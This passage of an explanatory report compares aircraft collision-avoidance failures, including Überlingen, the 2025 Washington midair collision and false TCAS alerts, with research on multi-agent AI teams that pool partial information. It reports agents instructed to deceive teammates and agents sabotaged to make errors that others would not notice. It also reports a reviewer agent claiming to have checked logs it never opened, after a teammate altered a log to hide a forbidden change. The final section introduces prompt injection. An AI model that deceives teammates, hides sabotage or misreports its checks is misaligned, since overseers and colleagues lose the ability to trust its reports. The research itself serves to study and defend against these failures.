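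Giving TCAS priority made sense because it coordinated both aircraft, while the controller had instructed only one. The controller's information was also older, because his radar display updated only every 12 seconds. He told the Tupolev's crew that the Boeing was at 36,000 feet when it had already descended to about 35,600. He also said it was on their right when it was on their left.

The controller was working alone at two screens while a colleague rested, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. Maintenance had disabled his visual conflict alert and main telephone lines. Controllers at Karlsruhe noticed the danger and tried to call him, but could not get through. TCAS had no automatic link to send him its advisories, and the Boeing crew's report overlapped with a call from another aircraft.

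TCAS could reverse its advice only under certain conditions, one of which was that the aircraft had already moved more than 100 feet apart vertically in the new direction. The Boeing and the Tupolev descended together, so they did not meet this condition. EUROCONTROL found that a software change developed before the accident would have triggered a reversal, which would have separated the aircraft if the Boeing's crew had obeyed it.

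The rule from the single-witness example, that an unverified report may only add caution, would not have helped here. Whether climbing or descending was the cautious choice depended on what the other crew did.

### Washington: a shared position that nobody in the cockpit received

On 29 January 2025, an American Airlines regional jet approaching Reagan National Airport in Washington collided with a US Army helicopter over the Potomac River, killing all 67 people on board the two aircraft. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, presented the board's full analysis to Congress (Homendy, 2026, in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*).

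| Equipment | Airliner | Helicopter |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder that replied to queries | Yes | Yes |
| ADS-B Out | Yes | Fitted but not transmitting |
| ADS-B In | No | Only through the pilots' tablets |

The Army did not require the helicopter to broadcast its position on that flight because it considered the route sensitive. The crew appear to have tried anyway. About eight minutes before the collision, they switched the transponder to a mode that should have started the broadcast, but it didn't start because the device had the wrong settings. Investigators found no ADS-B data from this helicopter after the Army installed the transponder in April 2023, so the fault had probably gone unnoticed for 21 months. A broken solder joint also made the transponder send the wrong aircraft address, but this played no part in the accident.

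The NTSB concluded that the missing broadcast did not contribute to the collision. The controller could track the helicopter by radar, and the airliner could not have received an ADS-B message. The airliner's TCAS detected the helicopter's transponder and announced "Traffic, traffic" 19 seconds before the collision. The announcement didn't include the helicopter's direction, and the pilots were busy turning towards the runway. TCAS gave no instruction to climb or descend because its designers had blocked such instructions below 900 feet during descent to avoid unnecessary alerts near airports.

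Investigators simulated a system that uses ADS-B data to announce where traffic is. It would have announced "Traffic, 12 o'clock, low, three miles, descending" to the airliner's crew 59 seconds before the collision and alerted them again at 35 seconds. The alert the crew actually received came 19 seconds before the collision. However, the helicopter was not broadcasting, so the system would have needed its position from another source, such as a ground station relaying radar data.

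The helicopter pilots' tablets could have displayed the airliner and given an alert 48 seconds before the collision. Investigators thought it unlikely that the pilots were looking at the tablets, which were probably strapped to their thighs, because the crew were flying low at night with night-vision goggles. The pilots would not have heard an alert either, because the tablets' sound did not go to their helmets.

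The simulations show when an alert would have sounded, but not whether the crews would have found or avoided the other aircraft. According to the Homendy testimony, replacing TCAS II with a newer system, ACAS Xa, and allowing its manoeuvre instructions down to 300 feet reduced the simulated risk of a near collision by more than 90 per cent. A version for helicopters, still under development, reduced it by more than half even with the airliner's equipment unchanged.

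The controller also depended on a report he couldn't check. The helicopter crew twice said they had the airliner in sight and would keep clear. When they first said this, the airliner was about 6.5 nautical miles away and was one of five airplanes approaching from the south in the dark. Investigators believed the instructor pilot had probably got into the habit of answering before he had found the aircraft. The NTSB concluded that the helicopter crew didn't know they were about to collide.

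Radio problems kept the crews from hearing other useful information. The helicopter crew missed the word "circling" in the controller's description of the airliner's approach, and someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone switch for 0.8 seconds while the controller was telling the crew to pass behind the jet. Airplanes and helicopters also transmitted on separate frequencies, so neither crew could hear what the other told the controller.

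The controller's own conflict alert sounded shortly before the accident, and roughly six seconds later he questioned the helicopter crew. Such alerts had been audible during 18 of his transmissions in the previous half-hour, and earlier research had estimated that 81 to 87 per cent of controllers' conflict alerts were a nuisance.

Better displays would not have removed the main hazard. AVweb reports that the NTSB identified the primary cause as a helicopter route placed close to a runway approach without adequate safeguards. Evidence of the risk had accumulated for years. Between October 2021 and December 2024, airplanes and helicopters near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other about 390 times a month. Airliners in the area also received about 15 TCAS resolution advisories a month. Helicopter operators rarely learned that their aircraft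 had triggered an advisory, and one operator changed its procedures when it found out.

The NTSB recommended requiring ADS-B In, with alerts the crew can hear, wherever ADS-B Out is compulsory.

### False collision alerts near the same airport

On 1 March 2025, several airliners approaching Reagan National received TCAS alerts about aircraft that were not there. Senator Ted Cruz told a hearing that some alerts recommended evasive action. He said that, despite a warning from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the Secret Service and the Navy had caused the alerts by testing anti-drone equipment on a frequency similar to that of TCAS (Fortune, 2025).

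The official account of the cause is fairly strong, though disputed. According to a letter published by House Transportation Committee Democrats, the FAA determined that the Secret Service had operated the equipment outside the agreed requirements. FLYING's *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts* reported the agency's denial while an investigation was still under way. Almost a year later, *US government counter-drone testing disrupted DC flights in 2025* (Shepardson, 2026) again attributed the alerts to the tests, citing the FAA and Cruz.

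None of these accounts explains exactly how the equipment produced the alerts. But the incident shows that the distance measurement is valid only if the signal TCAS receives is a reply from an aircraft. A signal that imitates a reply can make an aircraft appear at a false distance. Because pilots learn to obey resolution advisories at once, a false one could make a crew climb or descend for no reason. The rule to obey advisories would have prevented the Überlingen collision, but it also makes it more important to keep false signals out.

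### When satellite navigation gives the wrong position

ADS-B and AIS normally get positions from satellite navigation. Jamming drowns out the satellite signals, so a receiver loses its position. Spoofing imitates the signals, so the receiver calculates a false position, which a ship or aircraft may then broadcast without anyone on board intending to deceive.

Interference was widespread in 2025. In March, the United Nations agencies for aviation, shipping and telecommunications jointly expressed grave concern about it. During the fighting between Israel and Iran that June, the maritime data company Windward counted nearly 1,000 affected ships a day in and around the Persian Gulf. Ship-tracking displays showed some of them on land.

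On 17 June, the tankers *Front Eagle* and *Adalynn* collided near the Strait of Hormuz. Interference was an obvious possible cause, because tracking data had shown *Front Eagle* on land in Iran two days earlier. But the United Arab Emirates' energy ministry said initial information pointed to a navigational misjudgement by one of the ships. Although the false positions are well documented, their role in the collision is unclear. Analysts also suspected interference when the container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground near Jeddah that May.

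A case involving an aircraft was even less certain. After European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen flew to Plovdiv, Bulgaria, on 31 August 2025, the Commission said that jamming had affected the plane's satellite navigation and that Bulgarian authorities suspected Russia. The tracking service Flightradar24 said the plane's transponder had reported good signal quality throughout the flight, and Bulgarian officials later said they had found no evidence of jamming.

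Certificates would not prevent this kind of error, and comparing several ships' reports may not either, since one spoofed signal can mislead them all. Suppose two ships are 2 kilometres apart and spoofing makes both calculate the same position. Their AIS messages would suggest they were about to collide, but either ship's radar would still measure 2 kilometres.

TCAS can still measure distance when satellite navigation fails, because it times its own radio signals. That makes it a useful check on ADS-B, which depends on satellite navigation. A ship's radar provides a similar check on AIS, but only if nothing blocks its view. If another ship is hidden behind a headland, its AIS message is the only source for its position.

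### Why roads are different

A car could measure distance by timing radio replies, as TCAS does, but this would work less well on roads. Aircraft seldom have anything between them, whereas a building can block the direct path between two cars. A reply may then arrive only after reflecting off another surface, and the longer path makes the other car seem farther away than it is. Querying also takes far more messages than broadcasting when traffic is dense. If each of the 800 vehicles within range at a gridlocked interchange queried all the others once a second, they would send about 640,000 queries and as many replies every second. If each broadcast its position ten times a second instead, they would send 8,000 messages a second.

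Denser traffic also makes false alarms more frequent. In the US data, an aircraft had one relevant encounter every 61 flight hours. A car may pass ten others a minute. If one encounter in 1,000 produced a false alarm, a pilot would get one about every 61,000 hours and a driver one every 100 minutes. The designers of TCAS faced a milder form of this problem near airports, where aircraft routinely fly close together, so they blocked manoeuvre instructions at low altitude. As a result, the Washington crew received no manoeuvre instruction.

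Participation is easier to achieve in the air than on the road because authorities can require transponders in busy airspace and keep out most aircraft that lack them. A city street is open to old cars, bicycles and pedestrians that might not have radios. Yet even in controlled airspace, counting installed devices would have overstated participation, because the Army helicopter had the required type of equipment but did not transmit its position.

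A driver can often avoid a collision by braking, whatever the other driver does, whereas each crew at Überlingen needed to know which way the other would go. A fixed rule about whose instruction prevails therefore matters less for cars when stopping is safe, but it is essential when they have to coordinate, for instance when one must pull out of the way while another keeps moving.

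## Experiments in which AI agents each see part of the picture

A car approaching a blind crossing lacks information that another vehicle has. Researchers put language-model agents in the same position by dividing the facts needed to solve a problem among them, so that no agent can solve it alone but together they have all the facts. Because the researchers know the right answer, they can measure how well the agents pool their information and how much damage one false report does.

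### Five partial views of one object

In *When Truth Is Distributed*, Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026) gave teams of five agents 120 short stories in which people move an object from place to place. Each agent plays one character and knows only what that character saw, and the team has to work out where the object ends up. In one story, a turnip starts in a green pantry. Amelia moves it to a blue box, Hannah to a green bottle, and Lucas back to the pantry.

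| Agent | What it saw |
|---|---|
| Amelia | Her own move, from the pantry to the box |
| Ella | The turnip in the pantry at the start, and Amelia's move |
| Mason | The turnip in the pantry at the start, and Hannah's move to the bottle |
| Hannah | Her own move to the bottle, and Lucas's move to the pantry |
| Lucas | His own move to the pantry |

Lucas doesn't know that his move was the last one, and Mason last saw the turnip in the bottle. But Lucas, Mason and either Amelia or Ella can together reconstruct the whole sequence without Hannah.

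Each agent first answers privately and may answer "unknown". It then receives any messages addressed to it, reads a public board that lists every agent's testimony, and answers again. The agents then hold three rounds of public discussion and answer privately after each round. Yan and colleagues ran every story with three teams, each made up of five copies of one model: GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro or Grok-4.5. They counted a team as correct if at least three of the four agents other than Hannah, or her counterpart in another story, gave the right location.

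Before the agents communicated, no team had a correct majority, and more than three-quarters of the votes were "unknown". After an honest exchange, 72.5 per cent of teams were correct. Most of the gain came from reading the testimony, after which about 62 per cent of teams were already correct, before the discussion began.

Honest reports therefore gave the agents knowledge that none of them could have gained alone, as V2V is supposed to do for drivers. But the board made this easier, because the agents didn't have to judge which observations were worth reporting.

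### One false testimony

In the deceptive version, the researchers told Hannah's agent where the turnip really was and instructed it to keep the others from finding out. The agent claimed that after Lucas's move, the turnip went back to the bottle. In other stories, the deceiver instead claimed to have seen the object in its old place later than it really had, or presented an old report as the latest news. The other agents had the same information as before.

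| Outcome | All agents honest | One deceiver |
|---|---|---|
| Majority for the true location | 72.5% | 14.2% |
| Majority for the deceiver's location | 4.4% | 43.3% |
| No majority, or a majority for "unknown" | 22.5% | 42.2% |
| Majority for another location | 0.6% | 0.3% |

The share of teams that answered correctly fell by 58 percentage points when a deceiver was present, even though each story had a second, honest witness to the final move. All three models did much worse. Grok-4.5 was the most accurate when everyone was honest and the least accurate with a deceiver.

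Part of this fall reflects a lack of evidence, not poor reasoning. In her false account, Hannah accepts Lucas's move and adds a later one, which Lucas cannot rule out from what he saw. Yan and colleagues confirmed that the testimony in every deceptive story fits two endings, depending on which of the two witnesses to the final move is unreliable. The agents knew that one participant might be unreliable, but not which one. As with two sensors that disagree about whether a lane is blocked, there was no third witness to settle the matter.

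"Unknown" was therefore a reasonable answer, and many of the teams that failed to agree were rightly cautious. The clearer failure is that 43 per cent of teams settled on the false location, which the evidence did not justify.

The discussions suggest that this happened because the three agents in each team who had not seen the final move gave the honest witness's testimony less weight than the deceiver's. They mentioned the two about equally often, but in their statements they adopted the deceiver's in 70.7 per cent of cases and the honest witness's in 25.4 per cent.

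Yan and colleagues also traced each statement back to the testimony behind it. By the second round, 83 per cent of the agents that had relied only on the honest witness in the first had also taken up the false testimony. Only 38 per cent of those that began with the false testimony alone took up the true testimony. Fewer than 45 per cent of the agents that had taken up both testimonies voted for the truth.

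The false testimony kept misleading agents after the deceiver left. In a further test with GPT-5.5, the key witness took no part in the discussion after testifying. When it contributed no information, 93 of 120 teams still found the truth, because the other agents had enough evidence. When it left false testimony behind, only 37 did.

The position a car reports in a basic safety message is out of date within a fraction of a second, so a bad sender's influence ends soon after other cars stop accepting its messages. But an AI agent's false statement can stay in the written record, and honest agents can repeat it, so excluding the sender does not correct what they already believe.

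Adding three observers that had seen nothing themselves made the groups more cautious. When the observers only read the finished discussion, a majority of them chose the false location in 18 runs, compared with 51 for the original agents, but they chose the true location about equally often. When the observers joined the discussion, false majorities across the whole group fell by 90 per cent, and correct majorities also became rarer. With two witnesses in conflict, observers without evidence could hardly have led the group to the true location, but another witness to the final move might have.

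These effects may be larger or smaller in practical work. The stories are artificial, and all five agents in a team ran on the same model, so they probably shared its weaknesses. The researchers set reasoning effort to low for GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.5 and turned it off for DeepSeek-v4-pro. Agents that reasoned longer might have noticed more often that the testimony fitted two endings.

### Facts that only one agent knows

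Without a board that displays all testimony, agents have to recognise that they know something the others don't. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) tests this with HiddenBench, a set of 65 group decisions. All agents receive some common facts, which favour a wrong option. Each also receives facts that no other agent has, but doesn't know which of its facts are unique.

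In one task, four agents choose between three destinations. They all know that West City has well-supplied hotels and lies across a bridge. One agent also knows that the river's water level is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Together these two facts show that the bridge is about to flood, but neither rules out the bridge by itself, so an agent that knows only one of them may see no reason to mention it.

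Across 15 models, teams of agents chose correctly 30.1 per cent of the time after discussion, while single agents with all the facts were correct 80.7 per cent of the time. Human groups showed a similar but smaller gap. On three of the tasks, they scored 38.5 per cent after discussion, compared with 60.4 per cent for people who had all the facts from the start.

Li, Naito and Shirado changed how agents discussed 18 tasks to find out whether the agents failed to share the facts or failed to combine them.

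| Procedure | GPT-4.1 | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Free discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarises each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Each agent gives one or two facts and a reason to doubt the leading option, then all decide | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Every agent discloses all its facts at the start | 92.6% | 98.2% |

Once the agents had the facts, they could usually combine them. They failed mainly because they agreed on an option before the important facts came up. This helps explain why the honest teams in the turnip experiment did so well, since the board made every agent disclose what it had seen. Instructing agents to share everything worked less well, raising GPT-4.1's score to only 46.7 per cent on three tasks.

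Vehicles avoid this problem because a standard specifies what their messages contain. A car reports that it is braking without determining whether anyone needs to know. This works because engineers decided in advance which facts matter. That is harder to do for open-ended office work or programming.

The newest models are much better at asking for missing facts. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models in teams where a teammate had the decisive fact but didn't realise it mattered. They scored each model only on tasks it could solve when it had all the facts. The leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic passed 88 per cent of these tests, while open-weight models, which anyone can download, passed 30 per cent. HiddenBench's low scores therefore describe the models of 2025 better than today's best models.

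Even the leading models often miss information when nobody has pointed out that it matters. In one task, a supplier emails a purchasing team that prices will rise by 9 per cent on Monday. A colleague on leave has an order planned for that day. GPT-6 Astra found the order and placed it early, which saved £1,677. Claude Opus 5.5 read the email four times but protected only its own orders. In a hospital scheduling task, Opus noticed a colleague's mistake about a patient with a latex allergy and Astra missed it. Each model could solve both problems when it was given all the facts.

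Larger teams also produced false reports that nobody had planned. Wu and colleagues had an agent review its teammates' test logs, including one that a teammate had altered to hide a forbidden change. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 sometimes opened only a few logs, missed the altered one and still made a claim about all of them. This never happened with one or four teammates but happened in 74 per cent of runs with sixteen. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol opened all sixteen logs every time. An agent that received only the finished review could not tell that the reviewer had left most of the logs unread.

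A lead agent can also mistake a teammate's silence for a sign that the teammate has nothing to report. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) found that lead agents sometimes submitted their work before hearing back from a teammate they had contacted, and did so more often in larger teams.

### What a message needs to contain

A team can also fail when every agent answers honestly but leaves out necessary details. Suppose one agent knows which of two connector types a customer ordered and another knows which type the customer received. If both types are equally common, each agent alone can say only that there is a 50 per cent chance that the customer received the right one. The agents can find out whether the types match by telling each other which type they know about, but not by exchanging their estimates.

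Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, measure the loss as

information lost = H(Y | reported probabilities) − H(Y | all the evidence)

where Y is the answer and H is the uncertainty that remains about it. For the connectors, one bit of uncertainty remains after the agents exchange probabilities and none after they exchange types, so the loss is one bit. In a broader test, which also covered capacity and temperature, combining the agents' probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases. An agent that received the specifications was right in all 60.

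Agents can share just their probabilities when each has independent evidence about the same question. Suppose a machine has an even chance of being faulty, and three agents each have a sensor that is 70 per cent reliable. If all three sensors indicate a fault, each reading multiplies the odds by 7/3, so the probability of a fault is about 93 per cent. An agent that receives the three probabilities can calculate this without the raw readings.

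Vehicles face a similar choice between sending only their detections and sending the evidence behind them. Agents have an advantage because they can ask for the detail they need, whereas a car usually broadcasts without knowing which of its data a receiver lacks.

Chu and Shen tested the value of asking with one agent that had a repair manual and another that knew which error code to look up. Their messages could total only 64 tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. The team answered all 100 questions correctly when the second agent sent the code first, and 74 when the agent with the manual had to send entries without knowing the code. Asking was unnecessary if a compact encoding could fit the whole manual into the message.

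But a complete message is useful only if the receiver can interpret it. When the manual had 1,024 entries, the compact version still fit into 256 tokens, but the receiving agent found the right entry in only 22 of 25 cases. With more room to reason, it found all 25. These tests used fairly small models and rigid message formats, so the exact scores matter less than the distinction between whether a message contains the necessary facts and whether the receiver uses them correctly.

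### Joint decisions from partial observations

Many practical tasks require agents to agree on a plan as well as establish facts. In *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a leader and two workers divide ten tasks. Each agent knew its own resources and saw only part of a shared budget, so the team had to add the parts together. A plan's score was a percentage of the best possible result, or zero if the plan exceeded the available resources.

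The researchers compared these teams with a single agent that had all the information, and with teams in which every agent had all the information.

| Model, without calculation tools | Team, information divided | One agent, all information | Team, all information |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 80.3 | 91.7 | 95.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 53.5 | 79.8 | 87.8 |
| GLM-4.7 | 60.1 | 58.5 | 79.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 49.7 | 40.5 | 55.0 |

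When everyone had the same information, teams did better than one agent because discussion gave them a chance to catch mistakes. Dividing the information lowered the teams' scores by 5 to 34 points. For GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, this loss was larger than the gain from discussion, so one fully informed agent did better than a team with divided information. For the other two models, the gain was larger, and the team with divided information scored slightly higher than one agent.

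The form of the information also mattered. In another task, two agents planned a menu, and each knew about half of the ingredients in stock. When each agent also had one guest's numerical ratings of the dishes, the GPT-5.1 team scored 95.6, almost as much as a single agent with all the information. When the agents had incomplete written descriptions of the guests instead, the team scored 56.0 and the single agent 90.7. Agents in the menu tasks often overestimated how much of an ingredient was available, and the gap between the team and the single agent was larger when these errors were larger. Wang, Yang and colleagues had turned off the models' internal reasoning, so current agents might make fewer such errors.

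Other experiments also found losses after agents began to communicate. *Silo-Bench* (2026), which ran 1,620 experiments, concluded that agents actively exchanged information but often failed to combine it. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), pairs of agents with different views of a problem did worse than a single agent, and some invented facts that neither agent had stated. An invented fact is a false report even if no agent meant to deceive, and a receiver would have to trace it back to discover that it had no source.

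### Teams whose members all have the same input

Developers also use teams when one agent could read everything. The agents then spend part of their effort writing and reading messages that may add no information.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, state this argument mathematically. Let Y be the correct answer, C all the information available to a single agent, and M the messages that a team produces from C. Then

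I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A summary of C may leave something out, but it cannot reveal more about the answer than C does. A single agent could also write the same messages to itself, so an ideal agent with access to C would do at least as well as the team. Tran and Kiela found the expected pattern on questions that require several linked steps, when single agents and teams had equal budgets for reasoning.

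The argument doesn't apply if no agent has C. At the blind crossing, each car's message gives the other car information it lacks. In the online shop, one agent could in principle have access to the logs, the code and the release controls. The agents need to communicate if the owner divides access for security, but a single agent may do better if the owner divides it only for convenience.

An agent with all the relevant information may still use it badly, so the inequality doesn't show which arrangement works best in practice. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, keeping the total computing budget equal. The table shows the average success rate of single agents and how much higher or lower the worst and best kinds of team scored, relative to that rate.

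| Task | Single agent | Worst kind of team | Best kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +81% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | −35% | +9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | +6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19% | +2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −15% | −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −39% |

Averaged over all tasks and kinds of team, the difference between teams and single agents was close to zero. Teams did well at financial analysis because agents could study company filings, news and operations separately and combine their findings. The Minecraft tasks were strictly sequential. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the materials and crafted the item. A team assigned one agent to check the recipe and another to check the inventory, although both checks were easy. It used up its budget on messages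 about the recipe and inventory.

Kim and colleagues also estimated that when agents worked separately and nobody checked their results, errors in the record of their work grew by a factor of 17.2 compared with a single agent. A coordinating agent that checked the results reduced this to 4.4. These figures estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures, not the increase in wrong answers. Teams failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent, and the error-growth measure did not significantly predict performance once the researchers accounted for other features of the teams.

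Adding agents also helps little if the team cannot tell which of them is right. In *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026), a single agent's estimate of an unfamiliar quantity was within a factor of ten of the true value 31.6 per cent of the time. Averaging the estimates of 30 agents raised this only to 33.4 per cent, although at least one of the 30 estimates was that close 57.3 per cent of the time. Letting the agents revise their answers changed the result by less than one percentage point.

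Sharing can work much better when agents can test their ideas. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, gave agents 12 hours to work on problems such as speeding up software or writing computer-checked proofs. An automatic scorer evaluated each attempt, and the agents in a team shared notes on a forum. On one machine-learning task, teams of ten averaged 79.0, while the best of ten separate agents averaged 69.1. The best of ten such teams beat the best of 100 separate agents on 10 of 12 tasks.

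This is consistent with Tran and Kiela's argument. The agents began with the same instructions, but each tried different things and learned different lessons from the scorer, so they soon had information worth sharing. The scorer also protected the team's final result from false reports, since a bad suggestion might waste time but could not make a poor solution score well. Larger teams were not always better. On all four tasks where the researchers tried a single team of 100, ten separate teams of ten did better.

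Dividing a problem can also help because each agent has less to consider. In *Local Work, Global Progress* (2026), agents planned routes for robots on two floors of a building. A team whose members each saw only one floor met the targets for both floors in 19 of 20 runs, while a single agent that saw everything did so in 9. The team members needed no reports about the other floor, because robots on different floors could not collide.

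## Experiments on how wrong reports spread among AI agents, and how to stop them

A wrong report can start in three ways. An agent may make an honest mistake, as when the log agent in the online shop misreads an error code. It may believe something false that it has read, such as a false report from a faulty monitoring service that every payment went through. Or an attacker may take control of it by hiding instructions in its inputs, for example in a log entry. In each case the release agent could receive the same message, that payments are working, but a defence against one cause may not work against another.

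### Honest mistakes

Agents that discuss a question can correct one another's mistakes or copy them. In *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Jamshidi (2026) tested which happens more. Six agents running GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max answered 1,317 factual questions. Each agent then read its neighbours' answers and answered again, for five rounds in all. Jamshidi split the answers into separate claims and counted the false ones. The amplification factor is the share of false claims in the last round divided by the share in the first, so a value above 1 means false claims became more common.

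| Condition | False claims | Amplification factor |
|---|---|---|
| No interference | 1.8% | 0.94 |
| Two corrupted agents making matching false claims | 9.7% | 1.12 |
| One corrupted agent making false claims | 12.8% | 1.28 |
| A corrupted checker that accepts false claims | 16.4% | 1.45 |

Without interference, the agents made slightly fewer mistakes as they talked. False claims multiplied only when Jamshidi corrupted an agent or the checker. One corrupted agent did more damage than two, perhaps because it introduced more false claims (2,720 compared with 2,185).

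The sizes of these effects are uncertain because the paper's tables disagree. In another table, the rate of false claims without interference is 0.6 per cent. With a corrupted checker, false claims rose from 8.9 per cent in the first round to 16.4 per cent in the last, which would give an amplification factor of 1.84 rather than 1.45.

In these discussions, an agent that makes a false claim may hear a neighbour repeat it and mistake the repetition for independent support. Even so, in the runs with one corrupted agent, the rate at which agents adopted false claims fell from 18.3 per cent in the first round to 15.0 per cent in the second. With a corrupted checker, the rate rose from 16.7 to 18.1 per cent.

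The agents could use their general knowledge to reject false claims about these questions, but if the log agent misreads a file that only it can open, the other agents have no such knowledge to check its report against.

### Why different models make the same mistakes

Agents may also agree on something false without copying it from one another. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, against the 33 per cent expected if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. Models from the same company made more similar errors, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

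Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how much this weakens a vote. Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The number of independent votes that would carry the same information is

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, this gives 2.2. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise it above 1/φ, or about 2.6.

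All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The nine all gave the same answer 319 times, and 29 of those answers were wrong. Their majority vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time, barely better than the best single model at 71.8 per cent. With independent errors, the vote would have been right about 94 per cent of the time. Some pairs were ambiguous, and the right answer was defined as the one most of 100 people had chosen, but Kohli found that differences in difficulty explained only a small part of the shortfall.

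The same pattern appears when the answers are clearly right or wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models, and all 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5.2 per cent. A calculation from the correlations between pairs of models had predicted 2.3 per cent. Voting, or any other way of choosing among these models' answers, could therefore solve at most 94.8 per cent of the problems.

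Developers often try to avoid shared errors by having one company's model check another's. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, express the chance that both models accept a false claim as

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose each model accepts 20 per cent of false claims. With a correlation of 0.36, both accept 9.8 per cent. A checker from another family that lowers the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2 per cent. A checker that accepts only 10 per cent of false claims reduces it to 6.3 per cent, even if the correlation stays at 0.36.

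Gorbett and colleagues found a similarly small benefit from mixing families when they read the internal activity of 15 models. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another way of reading the activity, that share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent. A team therefore gains more from an accurate checker than from one that merely comes from a different company.

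### An honest agent that reads something false

Agents often work from web pages and documents that may be wrong. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) gave a false passage to one, two or all three agents in a team. None of the agents tried to deceive the others. The teams answered questions that covered common sense, moral judgement and factual knowledge.

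To isolate the effect of discussion, Becker and colleagues also took a majority vote among three agents that had read the same passages but could not talk. With one misled agent, discussion was never significantly better than this vote. On the moral questions, teams that discussed and then voted did 7 to 12 percentage points worse, because the misled agent sometimes persuaded agents that would otherwise have outvoted it.

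When two or three agents were misled, discussion usually raised scores, by up to 24 points. Misled agents gave the intended wrong answer in only 30 to 64 per cent of their first turns, so the right answer could come up. But after discussion, teams of three misled agents still scored 16 to 45 points below a single agent that had never read the passage.

Misled agents had more influence because they disagreed more often and because of when they spoke. The team adopted a misled agent's answer in 24 to 62 per cent of cases when that agent spoke last, compared with at most 17 per cent when it spoke first. Misled agents were not unusually persuasive, since an agent that disagreed with a colleague adopted that colleague's answer no more often when the colleague had been misled.

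True information often spread more easily than false information. On the common-sense questions, giving one agent a true passage produced 48 to 81 per cent of the gain from giving it to all three, while misleading one agent caused only 25 to 28 per cent of the loss from misleading all three. But in the turnip experiment, agents adopted the deceiver's testimony more often than the honest witness's. The results may differ because Becker and colleagues' agents had some knowledge of their own to compare with the passage, while the agents in the turnip stories knew only what they had seen or heard.

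These figures describe unusually effective misinformation, because the discussions used only passages that two other models had confirmed would support a wrong answer. On the common-sense and moral questions, the passages left out had a third to a seventh as much effect on a single agent as those used.

### One faulty agent in different kinds of team

The damage from a faulty agent also depends on which agents receive its work. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) put one faulty agent into each of six teams. They either rewrote the agent's instructions so that it made subtle errors, or altered its messages before the others received them. The other agents had no information about the fault.

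| Team structure | How the agents communicate | Performance lost |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Each passes its work to the next | 23.7% |
| Flat | All exchange messages as equals | 10.5% |
| Hierarchical | Some exchange messages under a higher-level agent | 5.5% |

Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchical teams' advantage to the higher-level agent, which sees several versions of an answer and can reject a bad one. In a linear team, each agent builds on the one version it receives. But the study had only two teams of each type, and they differed in size and roles. One of the flat teams had just two members, so a single faulty agent made up half the team.

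The size of the drop also depended on the type of task. Programming performance fell by 22.6 per cent, mathematics by 9.9, text evaluation by 5.4 and translation by 4.7. One wrong line can stop a program from working, while a translation with one poor word may still be mostly right.

Sabotage did more harm when the agents used a more capable model. When the researchers rewrote an agent's instructions, teams using GPT-3.5 lost 11.4 per cent of their performance and teams using GPT-4o lost 18.2 per cent. GPT-4o was better at following the instruction to make errors that others would not notice. Both models are old, and newer ones may be better at both hiding errors and finding them.

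### An agent taken over through its inputs

A language model receives instructions and data as the same kind of text. In an attack called prompt injection, an attacker writes a command into a web page or log entry, and an agent that reads it may carry it out. A false V2V message can mislead a car's software but normally doesn't reprogram it, whereas a message to an agent can change what the agent tries to do.

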